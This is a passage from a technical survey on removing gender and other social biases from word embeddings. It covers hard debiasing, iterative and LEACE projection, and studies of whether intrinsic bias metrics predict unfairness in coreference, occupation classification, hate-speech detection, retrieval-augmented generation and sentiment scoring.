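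Zhao and colleagues trained GN-GloVe on English Wikipedia and compared it with ordinary GloVe and a hard-debiased version. The average size of the gender component in occupation words was 0.080 in GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitional word pairs, such as "waiter" and "waitress", from stereotyped ones, such as "doctor" and "nurse". In 440 questions about which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she", it ranked the definitional pair first 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.2 per cent for GloVe and 84.1 per cent after hard debiasing. It ranked the stereotyped pair first only 1.4 per cent of the time. But most of the definitional pairs had been used in training, and on the 40 questions with unfamiliar ones, GN-GloVe ranked the definitional pair first 75 per cent of the time and the stereotyped pair first 15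 per cent of the time.

The added penalties slightly reduced accuracy on a standard analogy test, from 70.8 to 68.9 per cent. A greater drawback is that the method requires training from scratch, so it can't be used on pre-trained vectors, as *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out. The same is true of another approach the paper describes, which balances the corpus before training by swapping words such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father".

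### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that both hard debiasing and GN-GloVe left most of the gender information in place. They measured each word's gender bias in ordinary vectors by its position on the line between "he" and "she", then tried to recover that bias from the debiased vectors. They excluded words that are gendered by definition.

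In the clustering test, they took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women and the 500 that had leaned most towards men. They used k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the 1,000 words into two groups by closeness, without any information about gender. For the classifier test, they took the 5,000 most gendered words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and had it predict the original lean of the other 4,000. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated that count with the word's own original lean.

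| Test | Google News vectors | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbours, correlation for all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours, correlation for occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT comparisons from the 2017 study. They used men's and women's first names instead of pronouns, which the debiasing already handled. Men's names were still significantly closer to words for careers, mathematics and science in both sets of debiased vectors, although the result for science after hard debiasing was only just significant (p = 0.047).

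### Why the neighbours stay together

Removing a single gender direction hardly changes how close neutral words are to each other. The cosine of two word vectors of length 1 is the product of their gender components plus the contribution of all the other directions. In the Google News vectors, the average gender component of an occupation is 0.08, so gender contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to the cosine of two typical occupations.

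The effect remains small even for strongly gendered words that also resemble each other in other ways. In the three-entry example, let "receptionist" be (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "captain" (−0.6, −0.48, 0.64). Neutralising changes the cosine of "nurse" with "receptionist" from 0.97 to 0.96, and with "captain" from −0.18 to 0.28. "Nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist", so anyone who knows that receptionists are stereotypically female can guess the same of nurses.

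Removing the gender direction g leaves some stereotypes in place because the vectors also acquire them from the contexts that words share. "Nurse" leans female partly because it appears in the same contexts as "midwife" and "matron", and removing g doesn't change those contexts. Swapping "she" and "he" in the corpus wouldn't fully solve this either, because "nurse" would still share contexts with other words for work that women usually do.

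The 92.5 per cent accuracy does not measure how much prejudice remains, because an algorithm could separate many of the words by topic. Those that leaned male included "rookie", "training camp" and "knee surgery", while those that leaned female included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "diets". Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept such links, for instance among words about fashion or football. They had also described indirect gender associations between neutral words but did not measure how many survived.

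Gonen and Goldberg are more concerned about what software could do with the remaining information. A program trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to favour men from a few male-associated words on CVs and extend that preference to similar words, even if none of them were "he" or "man". The effect on a rejected applicant would be the same whether those words reflected a stereotype or just a topic that men write about more. The classifier's 88.9 per cent is more relevant to this concern because it shows that a program can learn from some gendered words and apply the result to others.

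### A regulator's test with six traits

Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), researchers at the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested hard debiasing on more than gender in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*. They removed six traits from each of six public models, including word2vec, GloVe, BERT and GPT-2. They then judged the models' answers to 95 analogies such as "able is to finance as disabled is to", which GloVe had completed with "welfare" before debiasing. The table adds up the biased answers from all six models.

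| Trait | Change in biased answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | +50 | 28 | 78 |
| Socioeconomic background | +35 | 19 | 54 |
| Ethnicity | +22 | 10 | 32 |
| Region | +9 | 8 | 17 |
| Age | +3 | 7 | 10 |
| Gender | −1 | 15 | 14 |

Many answers also stopped making sense. After debiasing, GPT-2 gave "uncle" for every analogy involving "man" and "woman", and vectors from the spaCy software package gave "unemployed" for ten of the 15 involving "rich" and "poor". This may be because both words were on the lists of pairs that defined the traits. Neutralising the rest of the vocabulary leaves few other words with any component along the trait's direction, so adding the difference between "poor" and "rich" tends to lead to a word on the lists. Some of the increase in the table is therefore probably a side effect of the procedure, not a sign that stereotypes grew stronger.

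The word pairs were another weakness. Gender has many clear opposites, but for ethnicity Dwyer and colleagues used pairs such as "migrant" and "citizen", and for disability "weakness" and "strength". Except in GPT-2, no trait's direction accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation among its pairs. The pilot is therefore better evidence that hard debiasing is difficult to extend to traits other than gender than that it makes vectors more prejudiced.

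On the WEAT, debiasing removed most of the stereotypes the researchers had found, such as a link between socioeconomic background and education. But like Gonen and Goldberg, they could still recover the original leans. A classifier that used each word's five nearest neighbours identified the original gender lean in debiased GloVe vectors with 92 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was above 77 per cent for every combination of model and trait.

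### Repeated projection

If removing one direction isn't enough, a program can keep removing directions until it finds no more. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to tell male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words apart. A linear classifier decides by a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so removing the direction of those weights leaves it unable to tell the words apart. They then trained a new classifier on the changed vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this 35 times on GloVe vectors.

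A linear classifier initially separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent after ten rounds and 49.3 per cent after 35. Removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as "woman" minus "man", only reduced it to 80.7 per cent, so the vectors encode gender in many ways that a hand-made list of pairs would miss. After the 35 rounds, the words no longer formed male and female clusters, and the three WEAT comparisons with first names no longer gave significant results.

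After Ravfogel and colleagues applied their method, the correlation between an occupation's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. They state that the method protects only against linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of a vector's entries, whereas a neural network can combine the entries in more complicated ways. The method did not seem to damage the meanings of words, and agreement with human judgements of similarity on one standard test rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

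Most of those 35 rounds may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared them with a single projection that removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection was about as good at preventing linear classifiers from telling the groups apart, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. But the 35 rounds gave better WEAT results.

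### A proof for linear classifiers

A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so if women and men have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives the two groups the same average score. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that in this case no linear classifier can predict gender with a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vectors, provided that the loss (the penalty for errors during training) is convex, as the usual ones are. The reverse also holds, and the result covers any number of groups.

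Many transformations make the averages equal. Their method, LEACE, is the linear one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance:

new x = x − W⁺ P W (x − m)

Here m is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the trait, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For two groups, this method removes one direction. For the 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, it removed 17 directions from BERT's vectors. Repeated projection removed 360 directions in 20 rounds and still left some information about part of speech.

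When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear classifiers could recover it no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting occupations from the same vectors fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Researchers also use LEACE for purposes unrelated to fairness. For example, *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies it to document vectors to remove confounders, attributes that would otherwise distort comparisons between documents.

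The guarantee has a limit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can be useful for ranking even when its average is the same for both groups. Suppose that a score is −1, −1 and 2 for three women and 0 for each of three men. Both averages are 0, but classifying everyone below −0.5 as a woman and everyone else as a man is correct for five of the six people. A program that learned its cut-off by minimising the usual losses would not find this one, but someone looking for such a cut-off could.

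The averages also come from a particular sample, so they may differ slightly in new data. They are equal across the whole sample, but not within each part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a linear classifier might fail to recover gender from all the biographies together but succeed among the nurses alone. In their work on biographies, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single occupation.

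### Protection against nonlinear programs

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear program from recovering the trait without damaging the vectors, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tried to make recovery harder with a projection designed to match the whole distribution of each group's vectors, not just the average. Training adjusts the projection to bring the similarity of vectors across groups as close as possible to their similarity within each group. If the distributions matched exactly, no program could tell the groups apart, but training only approximates this on a sample. Users choose how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the trait but also more of the other information in the vectors.

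Adversarial debiasing trains the vectors alongside a second program that tries to predict their gender lean, and penalises the vectors when the program succeeds. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on vectors trained this way and got an accuracy of 66 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent after removing only the gender direction. But the corpus was a single book, *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words, so the result may not hold for a corpus of normal size. Other researchers have applied adversarial training to CVs.

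### Several groups at once

A single direction can separate women from men but not three religions from one another. Manzini and colleagues extended hard debiasing to such cases by using sets of words instead of pairs and removing several directions. The method still requires someone to name the groups and list words for each.

Omrani and colleagues used the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology which holds that people judge groups mainly by warmth (friendliness) and competence. They found one direction from pairs such as "sociable" and "unsociable" and another from pairs such as "able" and "unable", then removed both from the embeddings. The same two directions work for any group, so researchers don't need a separate list of opposites for each one. A stereotype that concerns neither warmth nor competence could remain, and the theory does not account for cultural differences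 in how people judge behaviour.

Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation*, extended this approach to combinations of race and gender. They made more than 1,600 compound identities by adding the vectors of a race word and a gender word or joining them end to end. They then compared three debiasing methods on word2vec, GloVe and ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of vectors that also draws on a database of general knowledge. One method removes the warmth and competence directions completely, one removes them partly, and one subtracts the same vector from every word's vector.

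Two tests measure how much meaning survives debiasing. The first ranks identities by their closeness to words for warmth and competence, before and after debiasing, and correlates the two rankings. The correlation was above 0.99 for the compound identities in all three sets of vectors. The second measures how often the vectors complete analogies correctly, and scores were lower for compound identities. In GloVe, they averaged 0.11, compared with 0.19 for race alone and 0.24 for gender alone.

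Kocadag and colleagues take the first result as a sign that debiasing preserves the structure of the vectors, but it could equally mean that debiasing achieved little. If the identities closest to "friendly" or "intelligent" are the same before and after debiasing, the order that a stereotype would produce is still there. Kocadag and colleagues did not measure how much bias remained or how the vectors performed in an application, so the study shows that the method can handle combined identities, but not that it reduces stereotypes about them.

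### Removing associations or correcting decisions

The Princeton CITP post recommended leaving the vectors alone and controlling how a system acts on them. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered a similar objection, that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" might be a useful statistic in some applications. They replied that developers should err on the side of neutrality and use the debiased vectors as much as possible, because of the risk of amplifying stereotypes.

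The best argument for removing stereotypes from word vectors is that one published set can end up in many programs whose purposes its publishers don't know. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that existing methods for fair classification assume a defined task, with people to classify and a sensitive trait to protect. Word vectors have no such task until someone builds an application with them. Correcting the decisions each application makes depends on every developer doing the work, and it doesn't fix stereotyped search suggestions or other output that involves no decision about a person.

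One argument for correcting decisions rather than word vectors is that the right correction depends on the use. A medical program may need to use the association between a word and women, while a hiring program should usually ignore it. Dwyer and colleagues also conclude that researchers should assess bias separately for each application. Developers can count an application's errors by group, whereas a set of vectors can pass one test of neutrality and fail another, as vectors altered by hard debiasing did.

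Gonen and Goldberg's results are strong evidence against relying on removal alone, at least when the vectors feed into a program that can learn from clusters of related words. They didn't test whether correcting the program's decisions works better. The choice between removing bias from the vectors and correcting decisions depends largely on whether the program can recover what the debiasing removed. Linear methods can partly prevent that recovery. Ravfogel and colleagues apply theirs inside a trained neural network, just before its last layer, which is linear. They then retrain only that layer, so it has to make its decision from vectors in which no linear classifier can find the trait.

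Even then, the outcome may be unfair. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier without access to a trait can still have different error rates for different groups. For example, if women and men describe the same job in different words, a program could misjudge women's biographies more often, even with no information about who is a woman. Detecting this requires comparing the program's error rates for women and men.

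## Whether stereotyped vectors make applications unfair

The case for removing stereotypes from word vectors assumes that the vectors acquire a stereotype from text, that a program using the vectors acquires it from them, and that the program then makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues pointed out in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that about a third of papers on bias in language software dealt with word embeddings. They knew of none confirming that less biased vectors make applications fairer, although at least two earlier experiments had tried debiased vectors in a single application.

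Most applications that use word vectors also learn from examples of their own task, such as labelled tweets. To test whether stereotyped vectors make an application unfair, researchers therefore have to change only the vectors, retrain the application and compare its errors for each group.

### Gaps in recall and precision

Two common measures of error are recall, the share of true cases that a program finds, and precision, the share of its reported cases that are true. The invented figures below are for a program that looks for abusive tweets.

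| Target of the tweets | Abusive tweets | Tweets flagged | Flagged tweets that are abusive | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Men | 100 | 60 | 54 | 54% | 90% |

Recall is 26 points lower for men, so more of the abuse aimed at them stays online. Precision is 10 points lower for women, so the program removes more harmless tweets about them. Equality of opportunity, a common standard of fairness, requires equal recall, and predictive parity requires equal precision. Many studies report the F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The F1 scores here, 80 per cent for women and 67.5 per cent for men, do not show that each group does worse on one measure.

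### Whom "she" refers to

Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) wrote WinoBias, a set of 3,160 test sentences about people in 40 occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," the pronoun refers to the physician, and still would if it were "she". The researchers used US employment figures to decide which version counted as stereotyped. Only the meaning shows who the pronoun refers to in sentences like this one, while grammar helps in others, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient."

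Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested three systems, and F1 scores averaged 21.1 points higher on the stereotyped versions of the test sentences. The largest gap was 39.2 points, on sentences where grammar gave no clues, for a system of hand-written rules that did not use word vectors. A program can therefore acquire the stereotype without word vectors, for example from lists of how often each noun occurs with men and with women.

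The neural network they tested did use word vectors, from GloVe. They retrained it with the changes listed in the table, which gives the gap in F1 points.

| Changes to the neural system | Gap, meaning only | Gap, grammar helps | F1 on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Names replaced by placeholders | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Placeholders and debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
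| Placeholders and gender-swapped text | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

The system also trained on a gender-swapped copy of its training text, in which women and men had changed places. In the original text, more than 80 per cent of the people referred to with a gendered pronoun were men, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

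Debiasing the vectors cut the gap from 21.3 to 7.9 points while the training text stayed the same, which is good evidence that the vectors passed on the stereotype. The training text passed it on too, since swapping gendered words in it had a similar effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased vectors. These suit the task particularly well because a coreference system has to match a pronoun with an occupation, and hard debiasing makes "physician" equally close to "he" and "she".

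The WinoBias sentences are deliberately difficult. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues swapped women and men in ordinary text, the neural system's F1 score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, presumably because such text usually offers other clues. The large gaps on WinoBias therefore show how the system decides when it has few other clues, not how often it makes mistakes in normal use. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger and colleagues (2018) tested three publicly available systems with sentences that differed only in the pronoun. They also found gender bias, and its size for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

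### Guessing occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied a task closer to recruitment. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and removed the opening sentence of each, which named the occupation. They trained classifiers to guess the occupation from the rest. One used only a list of the words present, one used the average of the words' fastText vectors, and one was a neural network that read the vectors in order.

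For each occupation, they subtracted the recall for men from the recall for women. They then correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation, first with names and pronouns in the text and then without them. They also swapped the pronouns in the test biographies, removed the first names, and counted how many predictions changed.

| Input to the classifier | Correlation, names and pronouns kept | Correlation, names and pronouns removed | Guesses changed by swapping |
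|---|---|---|---|
| List of words present | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network on word vectors | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

All three classifiers were better at recognising women in occupations with many women, and men in occupations with many men. The classifier without vectors recognised 71 per cent of male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of female ones. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons but 11.6 per cent of those it identified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed in a simulation that the minority's share would keep shrinking if each round of candidates came only from those the classifier had recognised in the round before.

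The table gives little evidence that word vectors are the main cause, because the correlations are about the same without them. Averaged vectors made the guesses more sensitive to pronouns, but the neural network used the same vectors and was the least sensitive of the three. The recall gaps may partly reflect real differences between the biographies, since women and men in the same occupation may have different specialties or describe themselves differently.

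A neural network trained on text without "she" gave the word more weight in test biographies than a network trained on text that included it. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors, which let a network treat a new word like similar words it already knows. Deleting a word from the training text therefore doesn't stop a program from responding to it later.

### When debiased vectors widen the gap

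Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, kept the same task and biographies and changed only the vectors. They trained a neural network with ordinary GloVe vectors and with two debiased versions. Hard debiasing, the standard version, keeps gender in words such as "she". Strong debiasing removes it from every word, so "she" and "he" get the same vector. For comparison, they also deleted gendered words from the text. The recall gap is the average size of the gap across occupations, regardless of which sex it favours. The last column shows how accurately a second classifier could tell the person's sex from the network's internal vectors.

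| Version | Accuracy on occupations | Recall gap | Accuracy on sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |

Standard debiasing made the classifier less fair. Prost and colleagues explain that about 95 per cent of the words in a biography are neutral, but in ordinary vectors their small gender components add up to noise that obscures the signal from "she" or "he". Standard debiasing removes the noise and leaves the signal, so the network can more easily learn which occupations go with which pronoun. They don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so the tiny difference between strong debiasing and deletion means little, but the increase from 0.091 to 0.119 with standard debiasing is much larger.

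The same kind of debiasing helped with coreference but did harm with biographies. On WinoBias, the coreference system depended on how close an occupation's vector was to each pronoun's, and debiasing evens out those distances. The biography classifier could learn the link between pronouns and occupations from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, even if the vectors for "nurse" and "she" weren't close.

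### Raising and lowering the bias

Experiments with one or two versions of the vectors cannot show whether an application generally becomes less fair as its vectors become more biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore made many versions, some less biased than the originals and some more biased. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors on Wikipedia for coreference, and on tweets for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish. For each version, they measured the WEAT effect size, trained the application with the vectors held fixed, and measured its gaps in precision and recall.

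They changed the bias in two ways. Before training, they deleted sentences from the corpus that either expressed a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or contradicted one. They removed less than 5 per cent of the text, to avoid changing its size much. After training, they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which pulls chosen pairs of words together and pushes others apart. To reduce bias, it moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", and to increase bias it did the reverse. They avoided methods that remove a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had found that those methods leave the clusters of neighbouring words largely intact.

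The Spanish tests needed new word lists because nearly all the nouns for science and the arts in the existing translation were grammatically feminine, such as "ciencia" (science) and "novela" (novel). Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues instead used words with both forms, such as "científico" and "científica". To test bias against migrants, they compared names such as "Brayan" and "Agustina". The names came from a study that asked people which names sounded lower-class, and sounding lower-class is only an indirect sign of migration.

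No relationship between WEAT and unfair errors held across the experiments.

| Task | Relationship between WEAT and the gaps |
|---|---|
| English coreference | Moderate and positive for word2vec, none for fastText |
| English hate speech, women and men | None for precision; for recall, positive after Attract-Repel and negative after deleting sentences |
| Spanish hate speech, women | None positive; negative for precision with fastText |
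| Spanish hate speech, migrants | No general trend; positive only for recall with fastText after deleting sentences, probably by chance |

The researchers suggest that fastText was less predictable because it builds word vectors from fragments of words, so changing one word's vector also affects others that share those fragments. Even before they altered any vectors, the choice of program could reverse the direction of unfairness. Precision on English hate speech was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women with fastText vectors, but 4 points lower with word2vec vectors.

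The Spanish detector had F1 scores in the high 80s for hate speech against women but in the low 60s for hate speech against migrants. It therefore protected migrants less, regardless of the WEAT results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test their applications directly and to reserve WEAT for studying texts.

### The same test with matched words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had disagreed because they measured different stereotypes. One WEAT comparison tests whether mathematics is closer to male words than the arts are, while WinoBias tests stereotypes about occupations. Vectors could easily encode one stereotype strongly and the other weakly.

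They repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of vectors for each condition and took new WEAT word lists from the test data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotyped occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used pointwise mutual information to find words typical of hateful tweets and of each group, then selected from the results by hand. They added a comparison of tweets that a language model classed as sounding white or African American. The table gives rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the gap in F1.

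| Application and groups | Matched lists, word2vec | Matched lists, fastText | Original lists, both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, meaning only | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| WinoBias, grammar helps | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.09 |
| Hate speech, women and men | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.03 |
| Hate speech, white and African American | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.05 to −0.01 |

WEAT predicted the coreference gap very well when the lists were matched, even for fastText. With the original lists, it did not predict the gap, and the moderate relationship for word2vec disappeared.

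Katô and Miyao used the word lists both to measure bias and to choose which words to alter, so matching the lists changed the vectors as well as the measurement. In the matched experiments they raised and lowered the bias of occupation words, while in the others they altered words for careers, family, science and the arts. Moving "she" away from "poetry" need not affect how a system handles nurses, so the coreference gap may have changed little in the experiments with the original lists, leaving little for those lists to predict. The high correlations are still valuable because they show that the coreference system's errors grow steadily as the vectors link pronouns to occupations in a more stereotyped way.

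The two studies are therefore compatible. A WEAT score can predict unfairness when the application's decision depends on the association that the score measures, but a low score for science and arts does not show that the embedding is unbiased about occupations. Even with matched word lists and an effect size of zero, an F1 gap of about 10 points remained on WinoBias. The unbalanced training text probably caused at least part of this gap.

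Even with matching, the predictions for hate speech failed. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so the closeness of single words is a poor guide to the detector's decision. The detector also learns from thousands of labelled tweets, and if the people who labelled them misread African American English as abusive, it will learn the same mistake whichever vectors it uses. The scores such programs give to the names of groups raise further problems, which need separate tests.

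Research on language models has run into the same difficulty. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes correlations between bias inside a model and bias in its output that are weak or negligible when developers train the model further on a task, but stronger when they only give it instructions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) criticises earlier work for measuring bias differently in the pre-trained model and in the task. It used the same measure for both and found that bias in the model can carry over to tasks that users set in a prompt.

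### Retrieval for chatbots

In retrieval-augmented generation, chatbots answer from retrieved passages. The vectors affect which passages the language model receives, but they are not used directly to make decisions about people. Unfairness can come from the documents, the embedding model used to select them, or the language model.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) varied the embedding model in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*. They asked questions whose correct answer could be either a man or a woman, such as one about a famous athlete who broke several records, and retrieved one document for each question. They scored bias as the share of answers naming women minus the share naming men. All six language models they tested favoured men even without retrieval, scoring from −0.51 to −0.67. The documents retrieved by the original embedding model scored −0.25.

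Kim and colleagues then trained embedding models that retrieved more documents about women, and connected 20 of them, with different degrees of bias, to each language model. The bias of the answers rose linearly with the bias of the documents. A neutral embedding model would have left the answers tilted towards men. To balance the answers from Llama 405B, the largest language model, the embedding model had to lean towards women, with a score of 0.32. These results confirm more directly than most work on word vectors that bias in embeddings affects a system's output. But the study measured how often women and men appear, not whether the documents or answers contained stereotypes.

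Two studies of stereotypes reached opposite conclusions about retrieval, but they gave the models very different texts to read. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) found that retrieval can greatly amplify bias, while *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) found that it mostly reduced bias.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Parihar and Cheng |
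|---|---|---|
| Documents | 64,142 single sentences from collections made to study bias | Wikipedia articles and web pages, in pieces of about 250 words |
| Retrieved for each question | 10 in the main tests | 5 |
| Language models | 16 | 2 |
| Main task | Choose a person or answer "unknown" | Choose a stereotyped or an opposing word for a gap |

In one of Zhang and colleagues' questions, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the model must say which was the secretary. The only unbiased answer is "unknown". Their score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that contradict the stereotype. On such questions about gender, GPT-3.5 scored 5.2 without retrieval, 14.5 when the retrieved sentences were stereotyped and 4.5 when they reversed the stereotype. The score of o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, rose from 2.1 to 9.7 with stereotyped sentences. The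 effect was much smaller when the question itself contained the answer.

The experiment is close to a worst case. Some of the sentences came from the source material for the test questions, so a stereotype could appear in a model's input just before the question about it. The result also did not require text embeddings. With a mixed collection of documents, a search method that matches exact words instead of using embeddings produced the highest bias scores in four of the five models tested, although it retrieved the smallest share of stereotyped sentences.

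Parihar and Cheng scored a model by subtracting the log probability of an opposing word from that of a stereotyped word, counting the result as zero when the opposing word was more likely. The average for Llama-3-8B fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with retrieval from Wikipedia and 2.31 with retrieval from web pages, which is still high. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 on one sentence means that the stereotyped word is about ten times as likely as the other.

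They attribute the fall to the variety of the retrieved text, which may weaken the model's own stereotypes. But the result didn't hold for every model or use. On the same test, Mistral-7B's score rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and to 1.56 with web pages, though its bias fell in most tests of open-ended writing. When Llama had to reason step by step before answering, its score with retrieval rose to 3.41 and 3.53, compared with 2.77 without retrieval.

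The studies most likely disagree because their documents differed in content. Ordinary articles seldom state a stereotype about the people in a question, whereas Zhang and colleagues used sentences written to express or reverse one. A chatbot that searches an encyclopedia is closer to Parihar and Cheng's experiment, and one that searches an online forum may be closer to Zhang and colleagues'. Neither study made the embedding model more or less stereotyped, so they show how a language model responds to the text it is given, not which text biased embeddings would retrieve.

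When a system retrieves several documents instead of one, it is harder to predict how retrieval affects the output. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) controlled which group the document at each position represented, then modelled the bias of the answers as a weighted sum of the documents' biases. The model predicted the output bias for new combinations of documents in 17 of 24 settings. Some positions had negative weights, meaning that a document favouring one group in those positions was associated with answers favouring the other.

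Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a model questions with two correct answers, a man and a woman, and counted how often it chose only one of them. The preferences for men and women almost cancelled out, averaging −0.04 percentage points over nine topics, but the average size of the preference within a topic was 1.75 points. The search placed the woman's article among the top five documents more often than the man's on eight topics, yet the model favoured the man on four of the nine. These natural differences in ranking are far smaller than the ones Kim and colleagues created, which may be why they don't predict whether the model favours the man or the woman. Park and colleagues therefore based their correction on the model's answers and adjusted the ranking of documents separately for each topic. This cut the average size of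 the preference by 51 per cent, and by 40 per cent on a second set of questions.

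## Group names in sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Sentiment and toxicity classifiers can give a sentence a worse score merely because it names a group. A sentiment classifier rates how positive or negative a text is, and a toxicity classifier rates how abusive or offensive it is. Websites use toxicity scores to hide comments or decide which ones a moderator should read. If writers often use "gay" or "Muslim" in hostile text, the vectors for these words end up near those for hostile words, and a classifier built on the vectors may penalise any sentence that contains the words. A classifier can also learn the association from its own training examples, or from the judgements of the people who labelled them.

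### A sentiment scorer built from standard parts

In ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial for programmers, Robyn Speer built a sentiment scorer from standard parts to show that ordinary word vectors are enough to cause the problem. Speer took GloVe vectors for 1.9 million words, trained on web text, and a published list of positive and negative words. A logistic regression classifier learned from nine-tenths of the list to tell the two kinds apart by their vectors, and it classified 95 per cent of the remaining words correctly. The score of a word with vector w is

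score = log P(positive) − log P(negative) = β · w + b

where β is a list of weights and b is a constant, both fitted during training. A word that isn't on the list therefore scores low if its vector resembles those of the negative words. The score of a sentence is the average for its words.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
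| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The sentences about names have four words each, so the gap of 2.70 between the first and the last means that the words "Emily" and "Shaniqua" are 10.8 points apart, about the distance between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0). Speer saw the same effect in an earlier experiment with restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason.

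The list consists of opinion words, not first names, so differences between the names' scores must come from the vectors. To measure these differences, Speer scored 153 names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people. The F-statistic in the table compares the variation between these four groups with the variation within them, and would be about 1 if the group made no difference.

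| Vectors | Accuracy on unseen words | F for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

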